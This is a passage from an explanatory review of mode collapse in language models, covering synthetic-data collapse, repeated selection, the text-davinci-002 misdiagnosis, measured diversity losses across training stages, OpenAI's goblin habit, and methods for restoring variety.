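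Schaeffer and colleagues think the popular fear that future models will be useless is exaggerated. Earlier data remains available after a model is trained, so experiments that discard all of it are unrealistic. But Schaeffer and colleagues do expect some loss of rare kinds of text, which they consider a real problem.

Other papers use stricter standards. In a result known as strong model collapse, even a small share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) confirms this for linear models trained on a mixture of real and generated data, and shows that training in two stages avoids it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) repeats the warning about small shares and notes that the loop also includes repeated fine-tuning of a pretrained model. Strong model collapse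 is a limit on improvement, which is different from a loss of variety. It also doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who showed only that the error stays bounded.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues against judging the danger by average error, because a developer trains one sequence of models, not thousands. In the paper's experiment, any single sequence is certain to lose all its diversity. The natural reply is to point to Schaeffer and colleagues' timescale, since even an inevitable collapse may be too far off to matter.

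Whether the source of the data is stable may matter more than whether a machine wrote it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another, and finds that a model can train entirely on another's output without collapsing if the other model learns only from stable sources. Sources that drift can cause collapse. This fits Shumailov and colleagues' finding that keeping even 10% of the original text limited the damage.

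The dispute has limited bearing on the GPT-2 cases. None of these language experiments ended with the same line after every prompt, whereas OpenAI's run without a penalty did. Training on unselected text can make a model lose rare phrases, but such a rapid collapse needs something that favors particular outputs.

### Imitating only the preferred samples

People can introduce that favoritism by choosing which samples to keep. Suppose that 1% of a model's stories are about the sea and that a sea story is twice as likely to be kept as any other. If the next model imitates the kept stories exactly, the odds of a sea story double from 1:99 to 2:99. After ten such rounds, the odds are 1,024 times what they were, and sea stories make up 91% of the output.

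More generally, let w(y) be the relative chance that people keep text y. After k rounds, the model's distribution is

p_k(y) ∝ ρ(y) w(y)ᵏ = ρ(y) exp( k log w(y) )

This is the ideal result of reward training with a KL penalty, where the reward is log w and the penalty's weight β is 1/k. Each further round of selection has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

| Rounds of selection | Equivalent β | Sea stories |
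|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 24% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 15 | 0.07 | 99.7% |

A model can collapse through repeated rounds of ordinary supervised learning, even if no one chooses a small β. Each round may look like a mild correction, but the data become narrower because people select them from the output of a model that has already narrowed.

Stronger selection narrows the output much faster. If a labeler sees four stories and always picks one about the sea when there is one, the share of sea stories rises from 1% to 4%, 15%, 47% and 92% over four rounds. Real labelers disagree, which slows the process.

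The loop depends on sampling each round from the latest model. If people always selected from the original model's stories, the share would stay at 2%. Mixing in original text also helps. If half of every training set is unselected stories from the original model, and selection doubles the odds of a sea story in the other half, the share of sea stories settles at about 7%, which is much better than 91% but still seven times the original share.

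Repeated selection and imitation matches reward training exactly only with unlimited samples. With few samples, some phrases also disappear by chance. If people keep 250 stories out of 1,000, a phrase with a frequency of 0.001 has a 78% chance of being missing from the kept stories, even if it doesn't affect which ones people choose, compared with 37% for the full 1,000. The KL-penalized optimum would preserve the relative frequencies of phrases with the same reward. Repeated selection and imitation can therefore narrow a model further than the formula predicts.

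Few experiments have tested how severe this is. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave human filtering of generated text to future work. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) notes that several teams have proposed filtering to prevent collapse, but that no one has thoroughly evaluated it. Filtering can remove errors. The calculation shows only that applying the same filter round after round can also remove everything except the favored style.

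### The text-davinci-002 correction

The best-known misdiagnosis of collapse concerns text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus compared it with davinci, an earlier model without such training. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 replied that there is no one answer, in almost the same words every time, even at T = 1. It often gave each token a probability above 99%. When janus changed part of the reply and let it continue, the model usually returned to the same closing sentence.

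The narrowing also appeared on requests where labelers had no obvious reason to want it. When prompted for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its answers fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely than the others. Text-davinci-002 usually gave its most likely number, often 97, a probability of between 10% and 70%, depending on the wording. A prompt that imitated a Python program produced a much flatter distribution, so the model could still vary its answers.

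janus also tested whether the model merely behaved like one at a low temperature. In that case, raising the temperature should have restored the variety. At T = 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text turned into nonsense. An example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the leading token has a probability of 98.9%, one sensible alternative has 1%, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.1%. At T = 1.4, the alternative gets 3% and the nonsense 9%. At T = 1.9, the alternative still gets only 3%, but the nonsense gets 66%.

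janus originally blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, and named it in the post's title. The reasoning was plausible, because maximizing a reward tends to reduce entropy. Several sources whom janus considered credible then reported that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 that way. janus added a correction and removed the claim from the title, but left the observations as they were.

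The correction quotes an OpenAI blog post saying that the models available to customers used the same human feedback data and a "similar but slightly different training method", but it does not identify that method. Supervised training on samples that labelers had rated highly would fit the description. It would also explain how a model could become so narrow without reinforcement learning, since such samples may be much less varied than the text a base model learns from. Without details of the data, nobody can tell how much of the narrowing came from selecting those samples rather than from other parts of the training.

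janus thought that text-davinci-002 probably descended from code-davinci-002 rather than davinci, which further weakens the comparison. Code-davinci-002 usually chose random numbers much as davinci did, so the random-number result probably stands, but the other comparisons may partly reflect differences between the two starting models.

The case does show that you can't tell from a model's narrow, overconfident answers which training method produced them. Over several months, janus had told dozens of people that the behavior came from reinforcement learning, and nobody had objected.

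## How much variety do feedback-trained models lose, and what restores it?

janus had to guess how OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002, so those observations couldn't show which step removed the variety. Later researchers compared versions of one model before and after known stages of training. They generally found large losses, but the size depends on what they measured, and part of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers.

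### How to measure variety

A researcher can measure variety per prompt by asking a model the same question many times and comparing the answers, or variety across prompts by comparing its answers to different questions. OpenAI's wedding model lacked variety across prompts.

The simplest way to measure variety is to count distinct words and short phrases. To compare meanings, a program converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and averages the distances between pairs of embeddings. The Vendi score uses the similarities between texts to calculate an effective number of different outputs. For sixteen answers, it ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 16 if they have nothing in common.

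Average quality doesn't show a loss of variety. If one model generates ten different jokes that each deserve 8 out of 10, and another generates one such joke ten times, both average 8.

For problems with checkable answers, researchers often use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of ten problems, and after training it always solves four of them and never solves the other six. Its success rate on a single attempt rises from 30% to 40%, but pass@16 falls from 99.7% to 40%. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that base models overtake models trained on checkable rewards when both get many attempts.

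But pass@k can also rise while variety falls, as d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, point out. Let P be the chance that an attempt is correct, and q_c the share of correct attempts that give answer c. Then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ

expected number of distinct correct answers = Σ [ 1 − (1 − P q_c)ᵏ ]

chance that two correct answers differ = 1 − Σ q_c²

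For example, a problem might have four correct answers. Before training, the model is right 30% of the time and gives each correct answer equally often. After training, it is right 95% of the time, but 85% of its correct attempts give the same answer, and the rest are split equally among the other three.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on one attempt | 30% | 95% |
| pass@8 | 94% | 100% |
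| Distinct correct answers in 8 attempts | 1.86 | 1.97 |
| Chance that two correct answers differ | 75% | 27% |

Only the last row shows the narrowing, because it doesn't depend on how often the model is right.

### Supervised training against feedback training

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made the first careful comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate human-written summaries of Reddit posts, then trained a copy further using PPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05). Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1.

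Feedback training greatly reduced the variety in wording and meaning among summaries of the same post, but reduced it much less across different posts. A third measure, which counts how often texts contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. GPT-4, standing in for human judges, rated the feedback-trained model's summaries higher on average, even for news articles, which neither model had trained on.

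Kirk and colleagues also generated 16 summaries with the supervised model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. These summaries varied across posts in wording and meaning about as much as the supervised model's ordinary output, or more. The reward model's scores alone therefore don't explain the loss of variety across posts. But this is a mild test, because keeping the best of 16 can make a text at most 16 times as likely. That limits the KL divergence from the supervised model to 2.8 nats, and PPO can go much higher.

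Strengthening the KL penalty by raising β did not restore variety. Quality fell as expected, but so did the variety among summaries of the same post. This is hard to reconcile with the formula for the optimum, under which the model approaches the more varied supervised model as β grows. The runs may not have reached that optimum. Kirk and colleagues also tested models that follow general instructions and found no meaningful differences in variety, perhaps because the measures they used suit short texts and feedback-trained models write longer ones.

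### Nothing but good reviews

Researchers can also compare a model's writing with people's. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) took 742 books with ten reader reviews each from Goodreads and had several models write up to ten reviews of every book. A classifier labeled each review positive or negative. Because a model wrote at most ten reviews per book, an average above 0.95 means that all of them were positive.

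| Source of the reviews | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| Goodreads readers | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, pretrained only | 5.9% |
| Vicuna (Llama 2 with supervised training) | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat (with feedback training) | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

The pretrained model came close to the human figure, so the narrowing happened after pretraining. Wu and colleagues conclude that feedback training does the most harm. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback training, because Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat also learned from different data, and supervised training alone had already raised the figure from 6% to 45%.

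Asking Llama 2 Chat to write as a particular person lowered its share from 82.1% to 58.1%. Raising the temperature soon made the text less coherent. At T = 1.5, with sampling from all tokens, only 51% of the model's reviews passed a coherence check.

### Losses at each stage of training

Olmo 3's developers released versions of the models from every stage of training, which allows a closer look. Karouzos and colleagues followed three lines of models from the same base model. The Think line first trained on about 2.3 million worked answers by two other models. The Instruct line started from the resulting model and trained on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources. Both lines then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finally through reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero line used only reinforcement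 learning.

The table gives changes in the variety of meaning per prompt, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety in the Think line came from imitating two teachers, before any feedback training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarizes an experiment with the opposite result, in which supervised training preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. Both results are possible if the outcome depends on how varied the training examples are. Karouzos and colleagues favor this explanation, though they observed existing models and did not vary the data themselves.

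The loss of variety also differs between tasks, which the averages don't show. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning alone removed 37% of the base model's variety in the Instruct line. RL-Zero kept its variety but solved only 50% to 61% of these problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

Quality scores can miss a loss of variety. Among 16 stories written for the same prompt, the effective number of distinct stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 in both the Think and Instruct lines. Yet an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

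### Reasoning models and checkable answers

To test reasoning models, d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a set of problems that each have many correct answers, such as coloring the points of a graph so that no two connected points have the same color. A program checks whether each response is correct and identifies which solution it gives, so no one has to judge whether two differently worded answers are different solutions.

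Qwen2.5-3B was trained on five kinds of problem with three reinforcement learning methods. In 14 of the 15 combinations, two correct answers to the same problem were less likely to differ after training. The largest change was in Python programming. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training, it did so for as few as 22, depending on the method.

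Large commercial models also showed very little variety. Seven of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 99.1% of the problems at the three easier levels correctly, but two correct answers differed only 23% of the time. For the most varied model with fewer than 2 billion parameters, that figure was 57%, although it solved only 27% of its problems. This comparison can't show that feedback training narrowed the large models, because d'Aliberti and colleagues had no earlier versions of them to test.

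More attempts added little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the graph problems every time, but eight attempts produced only 1.16 different colorings on average. Even 512 attempts at each Python problem produced only one to four of several hundred solutions.

The loss matters in practice because people often sample several answers and take the most common one. On GSM8K, a vote among 16 answers raised the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4, mostly because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. But when Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, voting added 15 points for the one with more varied correct answers and 7 for the other. On questions designed to test common misconceptions, voting lowered accuracy because the models usually gave the misconception as their answer.

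Reinforcement learning can also make a model ignore differences between users. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), a model trained with GRPO was supposed to find out what kind of answers each user prefers. It asked eight users with different preferences the same three questions in the same order. Starting with the same question is reasonable when nothing is known about a user, but the later questions should have depended on the replies.

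### When one answer is better than many

Paul Christiano has defended some narrowing. If a user asks whether a claim is true and the model puts the probability at 80%, he argues, the model should say "probably" every time rather than "yes" in 80% of samples and "no" in the rest. Either of those answers would overstate the model's confidence, and one user in five would get the less likely one. Always answering "probably" has zero entropy across samples, but it describes the uncertainty better than a yes or a no.

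This works when a question has a best answer. It gives no reason to always pick the same "random" number or write the same story. Christiano agrees that narrowing is sometimes undesirable. He thought OpenAI should also offer the original kind of model, and gradually improve the tuned one until few people needed the original.

Some of the measured loss is welcome because it is a loss of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained for instructions with strict formatting rules, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems and less than 10% for another. The programming figures may be too low because they come from a measure designed for ordinary text, and the trained models' correct solutions still resembled one another in a comparison of program structure.

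Wu and colleagues also found both effects in code. They compared correct solutions to 100 easy programming-contest problems by people, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The models' solutions used a narrower range of algorithms and were often so alike that a plagiarism detector flagged them, while it gave the human solutions a score of zero. But the models were more than twice as likely to be right, and their programs ran faster and used less memory. Wu and colleagues worry that if many companies use such similar code, they may share security flaws.

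### Familiar text and narrow examples

Explanations based on the training objective, such as those of GX-Chen and colleagues, don't depend on who supplies the feedback. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put more weight on the people who supply it. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar, and Zhang and colleagues report that labelers in existing preference datasets favor typical text, a tendency they call typicality bias.

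The formula for the optimum shows why even a slight bias could matter. Suppose the reward is a text's quality plus a bonus of α log ρ(y), with the base model's probability as a stand-in for familiarity. The optimum is then

π*(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x)^(1 + α/β) exp( quality / β )

If the base model is three times as likely to produce one joke as another equally good one, the ratio would stay at 3 to 1 without the bonus. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 4 and the ratio becomes 81 to 1. This takes a bonus of only 0.33 units of reward, a third of the standard deviation of the base model's scores in the GPT-2 experiments.

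Typicality bias can't be the whole explanation, because the models in d'Aliberti and colleagues' experiments lost variety even when a program judged the answers. Every correct answer earned the same reward, however familiar it was. The likely cause there is that training reinforces whatever the model happens to sample most.

Narrow examples can have the same effect even when nobody prefers them. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno investigated an open model that kept writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse. They traced the repetition to 3,053 stories in the data used after pretraining. Other models repeat different details, such as the name Elara in Google's Gemma.

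### How ChatGPT learned to mention goblins

OpenAI has investigated such a habit in its own models. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors more and more often. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The source was a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. OpenAI had instructed models to use playful language in this personality, and had used a separate reward to train them to follow its instructions. When its researchers compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", this reward was higher for the answers with those words in 76.2% of the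 datasets they checked.

The reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but mentions of creatures increased by almost the same proportion when it wasn't. OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred. Some of the model's answers then became examples for supervised training. The researchers later found many goblins and gremlins in that data, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This loop of selection and imitation can narrow a model even without a reward, but here a reward started it.

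The goblins were a verbal habit rather than a collapse, because the answers still differed in subject and content. But the goblins show that a preference can spread beyond the prompts where training rewards it. OpenAI has not released the data, so outsiders can't check how much of the increase came from this one reward.

OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then and showed the habit again. OpenAI added an instruction against the habit to the prompt for Codex, its programming tool.

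### Catching the loss during training

Tracking entropy during a run takes almost no extra computation, because the program already calculates the probabilities. A steep fall would give early warning that the model is collapsing onto one string, but a collapse onto one theme in varied wording could go unnoticed.

Reading samples takes more work but can reveal themes and habits. OpenAI writes that no evaluation or training metric pointed to the goblins. OpenAI found them because users complained about the model's tone, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked that the check include them.

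The samples should come from unrelated prompts. If a theme appears in 1% of a base model's texts, the chance of finding it in three or more of 20 samples is about one in a thousand, so three samples about weddings would be a good reason to pause a training run. Gwern Branwen argues in *Generative AI mode collapse* that the loss of variety persists partly because it is visible only across many outputs, while each answer by itself looks better than before.

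Stopping early saves computing time, but it also gives up some of the improvement. In Cui and colleagues' reasoning runs, entropy fell fastest at the beginning, when performance was also rising. Stopping reinforcement learning early would have preserved little variety in the Olmo 3 Think line, which had already lost it in supervised training.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, restores all the variety the model had at that stage but loses everything it has learned since. This makes most sense when researchers have found what caused the narrowing and can train again without it. Repeating the training may cost too much for a large model, which could be why OpenAI dealt with GPT-5.5's goblins through the prompt.

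### Methods that train for variety

The strongest evidence for changing the training itself comes from d'Aliberti and colleagues, who tested a method called Re:Max. It stores one example of each correct solution the model finds and regularly trains on all the stored examples for a problem, with the loss

L = −(1/n) Σ log π(e_c|x) / |e_c|

where n is the number of stored solutions, e_c is the example for solution c and |e_c| is its length in tokens. If a problem has two stored solutions of one token each, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the loss is 2.31. With equal probabilities it falls to 0.69, the lowest possible value. A solution that the model found once therefore gets as much practice as one it found a hundred times.

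With a Qwen2.5 model of 0.5 billion parameters, Re:Max raised pass@8 by 90% over ordinary training and nearly doubled the effective number of correct solutions. Both measures also improved in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The models kept less variety when they practiced each solution in proportion to how often they had found it. Re:Max adds a training update on up to 16 stored examples per problem but needs no extra sampling. It does need a program that can tell solutions apart, so nobody knows how well it would work for stories. It also can't preserve a solution that the model never finds.

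Other methods change the reward, for example by giving rare answers a higher one. The methods d'Aliberti and colleagues tried worked well on some kinds of problem and made little difference on others. One of them, GAPO, nearly tripled the effective number of solutions on a task about choosing ingredients. A stronger KL penalty also preserved variety in these experiments, unlike in Kirk and colleagues' summaries, but it usually led to fewer correct answers. The penalty did better than Re:Max on two of the three kinds of problem that allowed a comparison, where the starting model's answers were already varied.

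Li and colleagues attribute collapse to reverse KL, so they match the model to a target distribution instead. Their method gives each answer in a sampled group a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the answer's reward and α sets how strongly the shares follow it. It penalizes the squared difference between these shares and the model's own, which it calculates from the average log-probability per token. Two answers with the same reward have the same target, so training raises the probability of the less likely one.

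On problems such as finding short routes, the method scored 43.9% for how close its solutions came to the best known ones, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On a version with images, it scored 43.1%, compared with 38.4%. The improvement on mathematics was 2 points. These scores measure the quality of solutions, so they are only indirect evidence that the model kept more alternatives. The target also covers only the answers in the current group, so it does not help recover answers the model no longer samples.

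### Erased or only hard to reach?

Users can get some variety back by changing the request. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for several answers together with their probabilities. For example, a user who keeps getting the same joke can ask for five jokes at once, and a program can then draw one according to the stated probabilities. A list of five identical jokes would be a poor response to that request, so training that favors good responses no longer works against variety. The method needs no access to the model's weights. Its main drawback is that the model writes about five times as much text for each joke used, and the stated probabilities may also be wrong.

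The fact that models can do this suggests that they still have the alternatives. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that tuned models asked to choose among options that should be equally likely gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, even though they could describe the correct distribution. The logit of the leading option was sometimes more than 14 units above that of an alternative. At a temperature of 1, a 14-unit gap gives odds of about 1.2 million to 1, and it would take about 830,000 attempts to have an even chance of seeing the alternative. Doubling the temperature reduces the odds to about 1,100 to 1 but also makes nonsense more likely.

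Karouzos and colleagues are more pessimistic and conclude that changes made when a model is used can't solve the problem alone. They had the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning first, which lowered accuracy on hard tasks and restored almost no variety. This is good evidence that the reasoning format didn't cause the loss, but little evidence about asking for several answers at once, which they didn't test. The 512 attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol have a similar limitation, because they repeated one question and so measured what ordinary sampling produces.

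Combining models is another inexpensive way to restore variety. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that different models converge on different answers, so responses from two models covered more of the correct solutions than responses from either alone.

Restoring variety to a model's ordinary answers is harder, because further reinforcement learning hardly ever samples answers that have become rare. Supervised training on new examples from more varied sources can help. It restored a median of 40% of the lost variety in the Instruct line of Olmo 3, which started from the narrow Think model. But this training used more than two million new examples, so the model may have learned new alternatives rather than recovered its old ones.
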